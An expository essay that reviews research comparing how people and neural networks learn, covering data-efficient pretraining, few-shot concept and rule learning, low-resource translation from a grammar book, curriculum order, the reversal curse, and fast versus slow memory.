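Patel is probably right that people are on a different curve. But this is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems, because any training improvement that changes the curve's constants also puts a model on a different curve.

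### Getting more from the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to make such improvements just to save data, since adding new text was usually cheaper than getting more out of old text. Researchers have begun to measure how much models can learn from a fixed amount of text when computation can increase.

The simplest method is to go over the text again, which for about four passes works almost as well as adding new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a formula for how quickly repetition loses its value:

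effective data = unique data × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]

Here r is the number of repeats after the first pass. Sixteen passes help about as much as one pass over 10.6 times as much unique data, and the benefit of adding passes levels off at 16.4 times. In practice the limit may come sooner. Patel and Han note that training for dozens of passes on a strictly filtered collection gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

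In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is close to the number a person encounters by adulthood. With standard settings, larger models and more passes over the data eventually worsened the results, because the networks began to memorize the text. The researchers prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. In Bayesian terms, weight decay is a prior in favour of small weights, so much of the improvement came from choosing a better prior by changing a single number.

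They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. When they extrapolated to unlimited computation, all these methods combined matched what the standard approach would achieve with 5.17 times as much data. They also trained a single model to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging at one eighth of the size.

A model can also generate extra training text for itself. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, even when two of them explain the same idea. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a collection for pairs of similar documents and trained a model to produce one document in each pair from the other. To do this well, the model has to infer what a document is about and express it differently. They then ran this model over the whole collection and mixed its output into the training data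 for models of 3 and 6 billion parameters.

These models did better than models trained on repeats of the original documents. On question-answering tests, they achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much unique text. The method relied partly on something outside the fixed collection, a separate, ready-made model that found the similar documents, but no stronger model supplied the new text.

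In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a network a prior without using any real text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed local rule. The researchers generated many grids, each with its own random rule, and discarded those whose patterns were trivial or close to pure noise. The network then learned to predict how the grids would continue, which it could do only by inferring each hidden rule from earlier steps and applying it.

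After about 160 million tokens of this, the researchers trained the network as usual on web text, mathematics or code. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from random weights, and its final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, was up to 6% lower. The grids worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the network's attention weights, which control how it relates each token to earlier ones. This suggests that the network had learned a general way to look for rules in its input. The rules of the grids contain no facts about language, and a very short program can generate the grids, so the experiment shows on a small scale how a compact genome could give a learner a useful start.

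These savings overlap and the studies measure them differently, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. Each is also far too small to account for a hundred-thousand-fold difference in word counts. They show that standard training leaves a fair amount of information unused, and that known techniques can recover some of it by using more computation.

Past progress seems to have come mostly from better training data. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's published recipe from 2019 to 2025 on each year's published text collection, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. These figures measure savings in computation, which can differ from savings in data. Better recipes also made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models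 cannot measure. Still, the result fits Patel's view that the data have improved more than the learners.

### What the 2026 loss figures measure

Newer figures from OpenAI might appear to show that the learners are now improving quickly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of data, and proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could share. He also published OpenAI's results, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

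In the Chinchilla formula, loss falls when a model has more parameters, when it has more data, or when a better method or better text changes the constants. A graph of loss against release date doesn't show which of these caused a fall. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI fixed problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used much more computing power. Of these, only the research might have let the models learn more from each token, and gw doesn't say how much of the improvement came from it.

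Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the scores if the company didn't correct for it.

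The curve also leaves out much of what makes current models useful. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar pretraining scores, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Measuring progress in data efficiency would require knowing how many distinct tokens each model trained on and, for reinforcement learning, how many problems and attempts it needed to reach a given skill level.

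## Learning a new rule from a few examples or from instructions

Loss curves mix the effects of data, model size and training method. Controlled experiments can separate some of these effects by giving people and networks the same few examples of something new, then testing both on fresh cases. People and networks still differ in prior knowledge, and this difference explains many of the results.

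### Characters from one example

For the best-known experiment of this kind, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems in a data set named Omniglot. In their main test, a person saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 different characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would give an error rate of 95%. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network, and 8.0% for a network optimized for this one-example task.

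The researchers' own program had an error rate of only 3.3%. It represents a character as a short procedure for drawing it, which chooses some pen strokes, builds each from small movements, places them relative to one another and adds a little wobble. Given one image, the program searches for procedures that could have produced it, then checks how well each procedure could also have produced each of the 20 candidates. This is the same Bayesian reasoning as in the number game, applied to drawing procedures instead of number concepts.

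All these systems had first trained on 30 other alphabets. The drawing program had an advantage because it learned from recordings of the pen movements as well as from images, and its designers had built in the fact that characters consist of strokes. When the researchers cut the training to five alphabets, the program's error rate was still only about 4%, while the standard network's rose to between 22% and 24%, so the built-in structure had replaced a lot of data. A version of the program that could use only a single stroke per character had an error rate of 14.0%, about the same as the standard network trained on all 30 alphabets.

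The human participants were adults who had been reading and writing for decades, so the experiment mostly tests each learner's prior knowledge. Someone who already knows how handwriting varies has little to learn from one new character and mainly has to compare it with the candidates.

Later networks closed most of the gap. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep networks as now close to optimal at the classification task. It also proposes a stricter standard, under which a learner must start as a blank slate that has never seen other characters. No adult meets that standard, so the human score on Omniglot isn't evidence of one-shot learning in this strict sense either.

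Some newer systems learn to read unfamiliar writing from their prompts. In *Classifying the Unknown*, Simon, Mocaer and colleagues (2025) built a model that identifies characters and symbols outside its training alphabet from a few examples, without retraining. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) reports that general-purpose models transcribed collections of handwriting better when given sample transcriptions. Most of the improvement came from the first two to four samples, though its size depended strongly on the model, the collection and the choice of samples.

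### Instructions in invented words

Almost everyone has experience with letters, so researchers who want to limit the role of prior knowledge often invent something. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught people a tiny language in which every instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. Four of its seven words simply name a colour. For one participant, "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The other three words are functions:

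- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

Instead of these definitions, participants saw two examples of each function and later a few that combined functions, for a total of 14 instructions with their answers. They then had to carry out new instructions, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The examples showed that "kiki" applies last. The part before it, "wif blicket dax", gives green red green, and the part after it gives blue. Swapping the two parts gives blue green red green.

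People produced exactly the right row for 84% of the new instructions that used one function and 76% of those that combined several. They got 72.5% right even when the instruction was longer than any they had studied. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or didn't finish the study phase. With them included, the score on single functions was 72%. The researchers also trained several recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same 14 examples. The networks started from random weights and went through the examples about 700 times, but none got more than 2.5% of the new instructions right.

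Two further experiments tested the assumptions people brought to the task. In one, participants were told that "dax" meant red and asked what "zup" meant. With only red and blue available, 18 of 22 people answered with a single blue circle, because they expected different words to have different meanings. In the other, participants guessed the meaning of seven instructions without any examples. Of 29 people, 17 gave answers that fitted three assumptions: each word has its own meaning, each word stands for one circle, and the circles come in the same order as the words.

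These assumptions let people rule out a huge number of possible languages immediately, but they can also lead to mistakes. About a quarter of the errors in the first experiment came from treating function words as if they named colours. A network with random weights starts without these assumptions, so the 2019 comparison mixes a difference in prior knowledge with any difference in learning procedure, and we can't tell from the 2.5% which one mattered.

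Later work gave the networks expectations in two ways, through design and through practice. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reports that a redesigned network, given the same kind of small example set, beat the human average of 82.8% on one part of the task. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used practice. They generated 100,000 small languages, each with its own random rules, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on all of them. In each language, the network received some examples and a new instruction in its input and had to produce the answer. Because the meaning of "dax" changed from one language to the next, the network could do well only by learning to work out meanings from the examples.

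Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and gave the network the 14 examples that people had studied. The network answered 82.4% of the new instructions correctly, and people answered 80.7%. On the longest instructions, the network scored 77.8% and people scored 72.5%. The scores are close partly because the researchers had mixed typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people make them. When the best of their networks always gave its most probable answer, it scored 100%.

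This design gives stronger evidence about causes than the earlier one. In a related test, a network sees the word "jump" only on its own and must then carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99% of these wrong, while the same type of transformer got 0.2% wrong after training in which word meanings kept changing. The failure therefore came from the training and wasn't a fixed limit of such networks. The ability to learn from a few examples can itself be a form of prior knowledge, acquired in earlier training.

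However, the network went through the 100,000 languages 50 times, and its error rate was still 100% on tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than it had practised. Lake and Baroni concluded that such practice prepares a standard network for a new task only if the task resembles the practised ones. Experience presumably also limits which new tasks people can handle, but nobody has to practise thousands of artificial languages before learning this one.

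Lake and Baroni mention preliminary experiments in which GPT-4 still had difficulty with this sort of recombination, but GPT-4 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports a newer, closely related test, in which language models receive the complete rules of two invented languages and translate a sentence from one to the other. Accuracy fell markedly as the set of rules grew and the sentences became longer. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, making up a new word and leaving a word untranslated. These errors suggest that keeping track of many rules at once is a separate difficulty from inferring them.

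### Children and networks sorting the same objects

Lake and Baroni point out that children aren't born with an adult's ability to combine words and may sharpen it through experience, much as their network did. Children have had less time than adults to acquire useful expectations. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tested 24 children aged five to seven and an image-recognition network on the same invented categories.

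Each child learned six categories, with names like "modi" and "zorg". For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds per pair. The experimenter labelled one, three or six of the pairs, either by saying "These are both modis" or by pointing out that only one of the two was a modi. For any other pairs, the experimenter just said "Look at these!" The child then saw 12 new objects, half of them modis, and had to say which were modis.

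An object's shape, size or surface pattern determined whether it was a modi. The researchers also varied how clearly the pairs revealed this. In clear pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the feature that mattered, and two modis had different colours, which ruled out colour. In confusing pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed in other ways as well, and two modis also shared a colour. The table gives the average percentage correct with one label and with six.

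| Feature that mattered | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Clear | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Shape | Confusing | 79 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Pattern | Clear | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Pattern | Confusing | 81 | 82 | 72 | 93 |
| Size | Clear | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Size | Confusing | 56 | 48 | 100 | 100 |

Across all conditions, giving children three or six labels instead of one made no reliable difference to their scores, whereas the network generally improved with more labels. Children found shape easiest to learn and size hardest, while the network did best on size and worst on shape. Confusing pairs lowered the children's scores by about 20 percentage points on average but barely affected their learning of shapes. For the network, confusing pairs mainly removed the benefit of extra labels when it had to learn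 a shape.

Averaging over all conditions would hide most of these differences. A researcher who tested only shapes would conclude that children learn from one label what a network can't learn from six, but would conclude that the network learns better if they tested only sizes.

The children already preferred shape before they began the task. Psychologists have long known that children extend a new name to objects of the same shape, which usually works because objects with the same name tend to have similar shapes. The network had no pretraining, so it had no experience of what names usually refer to. Qiu and Leong cite earlier work in which simple networks also acquired a preference for shape after only three or four examples and then learned new names more efficiently.

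The children and the network saw the same pictures, but they were also trained and scored differently. The network went through its training 200 times, and for unlabelled pairs it still received a signal for whether the two objects belonged together, which the children didn't get. A child's score was the number of modis correctly identified out of six, which seems to ignore objects wrongly called modis, while the network's score covered every image. The children provided only 144 results across 18 conditions, or about eight for each figure in the full set. The broad pattern is probably sound, but a difference of ten points between two of the children's figures means little. Because the children and the network differed in both prior knowledge and learning procedure, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two, although the shape results point strongly to prior knowledge.

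### Learning a language from a grammar book

The children heard names but never a definition. If someone had told them that modis are the striped ones, they would have needed no examples. Language models can take in explanations through the prompt, so researchers have tested whether the models can use a long one.

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test of translation between English and Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from the models' training data. The model gets a grammar book written by a linguist, a word list and some example sentences. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the first results for translation into Kalamang. Translations are scored from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how much they overlap with a reference translation in short sequences of letters. The best early system, which could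 fit only parts of the book into its prompt, scored 45.8. A human linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire book into its prompt, later scored 59.1.

A model seemed to have learned a language from a grammar book about as well as a trained linguist. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) doubted this interpretation in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They noted that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the linguist might have picked up some of the language from the test itself. The original test also hadn't separated the two parts of a grammar book, its explanations and its translated examples.

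Aycock and colleagues therefore split the book in two and gave the parts to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their measure, chrF++, also accounts for word order, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| What the prompt contained | Words in the prompt | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
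| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

A plain word list helped more than the explanations, which make up four fifths of the book. Adding the explanations to the examples improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points but didn't improve translation into English. When the researchers tidied up the examples and added word-by-word annotations, the whole book beat the examples by only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang. Among prompts limited to the book's own material, the best one for translating into Kalamang contained only a few of the book's example sentences, chosen for their similarity to each word in the test sentence.

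A statistical analysis suggested that this was because the scores closely followed the share of the test sentences' words that appeared somewhere in the prompt, whatever else it contained. The explanations presumably helped as much as they did because they also mention Kalamang words.

Aycock and colleagues also showed the model pairs of Kalamang sentences, one original and one with its words in the wrong order, and asked it to pick the original. Giving it a standardized list of the language's features, such as its word order, improved accuracy by up to 3 percentage points over the examples alone. The model could apparently use grammatical information when it came in a suitable form and the task depended on it.

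Aycock and colleagues tentatively conclude that models and people learn translation differently, because education research has found that people learn such tasks better from worked examples with explanations than by discovery. This is a weak basis for a comparison. Their experiment had no human learners, and the linguist in the original test had the whole book, so we don't know how a linguist would have done with the examples alone. The linguist also had professional training in reading such books, and the models already had knowledge of many other languages. The task therefore tests how well each learner can apply existing knowledge to new material, and we can learn very little from it about how either acquired that knowledge.

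Studies of other languages mostly agree that grammar explanations help little. Shaw and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo translated better without the full grammar book in all but three cases. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that selected grammar passages helped little with Manchu overall, though they helped with some sentences.

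Shaw and colleagues tested Kanuri, which has almost ten million speakers but few digital texts. They suspected that chrF might be too crude to show the value of grammar, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. So they asked native speakers to judge how natural the translations sounded, and had speakers translate them back so that an English speaker could judge whether the meaning was preserved. Example sentences still helped more than the grammar, which was better than nothing but not enough by itself. The models were better at conveying meaning than at producing natural sentences.

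More recent work tries to get around the problem by changing the material or the model. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes using grammar books to generate artificial training sentences, which turns explanations into examples. This beat the baseline in most settings for Kalamang but rarely for Mandan, and too many generated sentences made the results sharply worse. Because the study used one book per language, its results don't show whether the difference came from the languages or from how the books were written.

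In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use reference material better. During training, each prompt contained dictionary entries, similar example sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. They fine-tuned one version of the model on the correct translations and trained the other by reinforcement learning, with the chrF score of its own translation as the reward.

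On languages from the training set, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning, with one model scoring a chrF of 60 after fine-tuning and 52 after reinforcement learning. On five languages unrelated to most of the training data, reinforcement learning did better. The same model averaged 27 after reinforcement learning and 9 after fine-tuning, compared with 18 before either. Fine-tuning had taught the model particular languages but damaged its ability to work with new ones, while reinforcement learning had improved its use of the prompt. As in Lake and Baroni's experiment, training on suitable tasks made a network better at learning something else. A score of 27 is still poor, and because the prompts mixed all the materials together, the result doesn't show that the models learned to use the grammar passages in particular.

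### The order of teaching

Teachers usually present a rule before its exceptions. English learners meet "walked" and "jumped" before "went". In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested why this helps in an experiment that matched people and networks trial by trial.

The 207 participants learned to classify pictures of bugs as good or bad. The bugs' wings, antennae and body pattern each came in two versions, making eight different bugs. For six of them, the wings alone gave the right answer. The other two were exceptions, which a learner could identify only by combining all three features. Over 240 trials, with feedback after each, everyone saw every bug equally often. One group started with only rule-following bugs and met more and more exceptions later. A second group saw a constant mixture, and a third started with many exceptions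 that gradually disappeared.

For each participant, the researchers trained a separate small network, with 32 internal units, on the same sequence of bugs that the participant saw. Each network started with very small random weights and adjusted them after every trial. The table shows how many learners followed the rule and its exceptions in a final test.

| Order of teaching | People | Networks |
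|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions later | 65% | 51% |
| Constant mixture | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions first, then only the rule | 19% | 29% |

People and networks also followed a similar course as they learned. With the constant mixture, both learned the rule first and applied it to everything, so they initially did worse than chance on the exceptions, and some never got past this stage.

The researchers could see how this happens in the networks. The wings predict the answer in three quarters of cases, so they push the weights consistently in one direction. Each of the other two features predicts nothing by itself, and their effects on the weights tend to cancel out. The networks' internal responses to the eight bugs therefore line up along a single dimension that corresponds to the rule. Once the units hardly respond to a feature, errors involving it change the weights only slightly,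 which makes it hard to recover the response. As the share of exceptions grows, they produce enough consistent errors to separate the networks' responses to the two exceptional bugs from their responses to the others.

If this explanation is right, teaching the rule first should help most when a learner already expects a simple rule. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, one group first practised classifying different bugs by a single feature, and another practised classifying bugs by a combination of two. Teaching the rule first raised the share of people who mastered the exceptions from 42% to 79% after one-feature practice, but only from 51% to 73% after two-feature practice. Networks showed the same pattern, gaining about 5 percentage points in accuracy on the exceptions after one-feature practice and about 2 after two-feature practice. This difference disappeared when the researchers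 froze the networks' internal responses so that practice couldn't change them.

The first of these experiments tests the learning procedure. Participants were randomly assigned to an order, so prior knowledge can't explain the differences between groups. The second deliberately changes prior knowledge and shows that it can hinder learning, since someone who has learned to ignore a feature has to unlearn that first. Rubruck and colleagues also mention a separate 2026 study in which adults benefited from seeing exceptions late but children didn't. This fits their account if adults have more to unlearn.

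The results are good evidence that people and networks share a tendency to find simple rules first and then get stuck on them. They don't show that the brain adjusts its connections as a network does, since other procedures could have the same tendency. The researchers also chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random errors to match the human results, which partly explains why the networks learned at a similar speed. The benefit of teaching the rule first was more robust, appearing in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

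The networks still learned quickly, starting from random weights and using 240 trials, the same number as people. However, each network received a bug as three numbers, one for each feature that could matter, while people had to look at a picture and work out which features to consider. Finding such features in raw data is much of what usually makes networks slow to learn, and here the researchers had already done it.

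People who learned the rule first did better on both the exceptions and the rule-following bugs. The networks still differed from them in one respect: they became slightly less accurate on the rule-following bugs, because learning the exceptions had partly overwritten the rule. A final block of mixed practice removed this loss.

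## Learning new facts by retraining and by reading

The networks in the bug experiment could learn only by changing their weights. A language model can learn new facts that way, through fine-tuning, or by reading them in its prompt. Han and McClelland compared both methods with human learning in their experiment on an invented ranking of chess players. The experiment also tested what the people and models could infer from the statements they had learned.

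### An invented chess ranking

The ranking ordered five people by chess skill. Everyone in the study knew who they were, but there is no accepted answer to how well they played. Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy filled first, third and fifth place in varying order. Einstein and Presley filled second and fourth, with Einstein higher in one condition, as most people would expect, and Presley higher in the other.

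Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, and the two names in a pair always came in the same order. For example, someone might judge "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", but would never see a statement about that pair that named Einstein first. The four neighbouring pairs gave eight statements. People judged each statement 20 times and found out after each answer whether it was right. They then judged 40 statements without feedback: the eight they had learned, eight with the names reversed, and 24 about pairs who weren't neighbours.

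The models were DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on the learned statements | Test score, Einstein above Presley | Test score, Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 10 | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 79% | 73% |

Poor memory doesn't explain the models' lower test scores, because every fine-tuning run ended with 100% accuracy on the learned statements, while people averaged about 97%. But the models scored at chance on the reversed statements. Since learned and reversed statements each made up a fifth of the test, the models must have scored about 81% and 71% on the remaining pairs. They therefore did better on pairs that weren't in their training than on reversals of pairs they had learned perfectly. Han and McClelland suspect that the names at the two ends of the ranking are easier to learn. A model that has learned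 only that the top name usually wins can answer many questions about distant pairs without having learned the full order.

With the statements and answers in their prompts, the models needed at most two repetitions. They did better on the test than after fine-tuning, but still worse than people. When Presley ranked above Einstein, they had particular trouble with pairs of names that had one or two others between them, even when they could reason step by step before answering.

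Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influenced people less than they influenced models, but the evidence is fairly thin. People scored 4.6 percentage points lower when Presley ranked above Einstein, and fine-tuned models scored 5.8 points lower. Only the difference for models was statistically reliable, but that may be because the comparison had 180 fine-tuning runs and only 54 people.

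Nobody had told participants to build a ranking, but after the test, 37 reported that they had mostly relied on an explicit one they kept in mind. They scored about 10 points higher than the other 17 and judged distant pairs about as quickly as learned ones. The others slowed down when the names were reversed or when they had to link two statements.

Llama 3.1 70B could use a ranking just as well when given one. With the five names in order on one line of its prompt, it answered almost perfectly and needed about the same amount of reasoning for every question. With only the statements relevant to each question, it reached roughly human accuracy but needed more reasoning for pairs further apart in the ranking. So the model's difficulty was in combining the statements into a ranking. It is less certain that building a ranking made people accurate, since people who had learned the statements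 well would also have found it easier to build one.

The experiment has other limits. Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and excluded the 18 who scored below 80% in the last four repetitions. Excluding them makes sense for testing what people infer from facts they have learned, but it makes people look like more reliable learners than they are. The researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024 and used only one kind of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

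A model's weights can hold something like a ranking after enough training. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, taught 40 people an order of seven items. People answering from memory were more accurate the further apart two items were in the order. When they had to reason about new items from statements on the screen, they became slower and less accurate as that distance grew. The likely reason for the difference is that distant positions on a remembered scale are hard to confuse, while a chain of statements takes one step per link, and each step can go wrong.

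When comparing country populations learned in pretraining, 15 of 18 language models did better on countries that were far apart in the ranking. When the prompt gave them invented facts about people's heights, the same 15 models did worse on people who were far apart in height order. The pretraining data presumably mentioned the countries in a vast number of sentences, whereas many of Han and McClelland's participants built their ranking from eight statements.

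### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already named the failure on reversed statements in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about made-up celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. When the researchers then described a celebrity and asked for the name, GPT-3 answered correctly 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In that second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so the training had no detectable effect on recall in that direction. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better.

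The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When given the parents' names, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

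People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as stark as the one they reported, and people in the ranking experiment stayed accurate on reversed statements.

The failure follows from how each training step depends on word order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified network trained on only one direction, the weights that would store the other direction stay at zero.

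One remedy is to train the model on text in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added a copy of the training text with the word order reversed, but kept names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks. Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in.

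Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether hiding words during training gives a model a single fact it can use both ways. With ordinary fine-tuning, a version of Google's Gemma 3 still scored close to zero on reversed questions about the made-up celebrities. Training with hidden words raised its score to 45%, and an older type of model designed for such training reached 86%. Both scores fell to zero if the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, because the models had to practise predicting the name from the description.

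The networks' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse also remained far apart, as if the two were stored separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for linear connections between the two, so they could have missed a more complicated one. Still, their results suggest that a model can pass a reversal test without having learned what a person learns from hearing the fact once.

### The same facts in the prompt

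The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. To measure how general this advantage is, Lampinen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. On reversed questions about the made-up celebrities, the model was almost always right with the whole data set in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers, because it kept choosing names that had come at the ends of sentences in training.

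The gap was smaller on other tests. In one, the researchers invented words for 110 categories of animals and objects and wrote short articles about how the categories were related. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer, just as someone who has forgotten that an eagle is a bird could still guess it from the wings. Reading the articles in the prompt still helped more overall, but it made little difference when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to. The models also handled very long prompts poorly, so for the largest data sets the researchers included only an eighth of the documents.

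A network doesn't automatically reason well about what it reads, either. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes small networks that learned to answer questions about rankings given in their input. Networks trained only on questions about neighbours could look up neighbouring pairs but couldn't infer how distant items compared, while networks whose training included distant pairs could. As in Lake and Baroni's work on invented languages, the networks had to learn to use new information flexibly.

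Lampinen and colleagues used in-context learning to address the weakness of fine-tuning. They put the training documents into a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the reversed celebrity questions as it had when reading the documents in its prompt, and it did better on many other tests.

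This adds no outside information about the invented facts. The model uses computation to make explicit what the documents already implied, much as people did when they turned eight statements into a ranking. But people did it unprompted, while the developers had to set up the process and choose which kinds of conclusions to generate. A conclusion that nobody thought to include could still be missing when a user needs it.

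### Fast and slow memory

In 1995, McClelland, who later worked on several of these experiments, and two colleagues published an explanation for how people avoid the problem. According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus can later replay its memories, so that the neocortex absorbs them gradually alongside everything else.

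The original argument for having two systems was that if the neocortex changed enough to store a new fact at once, it could damage older knowledge that depends on the same connections. A separate fast system removes the need for such large changes.

Language models have rough equivalents of both parts in their context and their weights, but no standard way to move information from one to the other. Someone who hears a fact on Monday can often still reason about it on Friday. A model can reason flexibly about a fact in its context, but it loses the fact when the context is gone unless the fact is also stored in its weights, where it may be hard to use flexibly.

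Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that fast memory also preserves information that may become useful later. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, so they had learned the locations before they needed them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a network's weights mainly encode what helps with the current training task, whereas a stored memory of the whole experience can be used for purposes nobody foresaw.

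To test this, the researchers trained networks from random weights on thousands of invented relations, such as one thing containing another. They presented nearly all the relations in both directions but held back 200 reversals. The networks recalled the original facts and could reverse a relation when it was in their input, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reversals. The researchers added earlier training documents to the input of a second version, which answered most of the held-back reversals correctly. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, such retrieval also helped networks find objects they had often passed but never had as a goal, though they still did much worse than with practised goals.

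Retrieval in these experiments was artificially good because the researchers always included a relevant document. A real memory system has to find the right document among millions, and the reversed question may not closely resemble the stored fact. Retrieval also helped much less when no training document contained a relation in both directions, which gave the networks little chance to learn how to use what they retrieved. Accuracy on the held-back reversals was then about 12%.

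The theory fits reasonably well with what is known about the brain. Damage to the hippocampus impairs some but not all forms of this learning in animals. Software that saves a model's notes and files for later prompts is a crude version of the fast system.

### Losing old knowledge

The interference that the two-system theory describes is a serious problem for networks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes weights that older abilities depend on, and those abilities can quickly get much worse. The usual protection is to mix old material into the new training, but the amount of old material to repeat grows as the model is trained on more.

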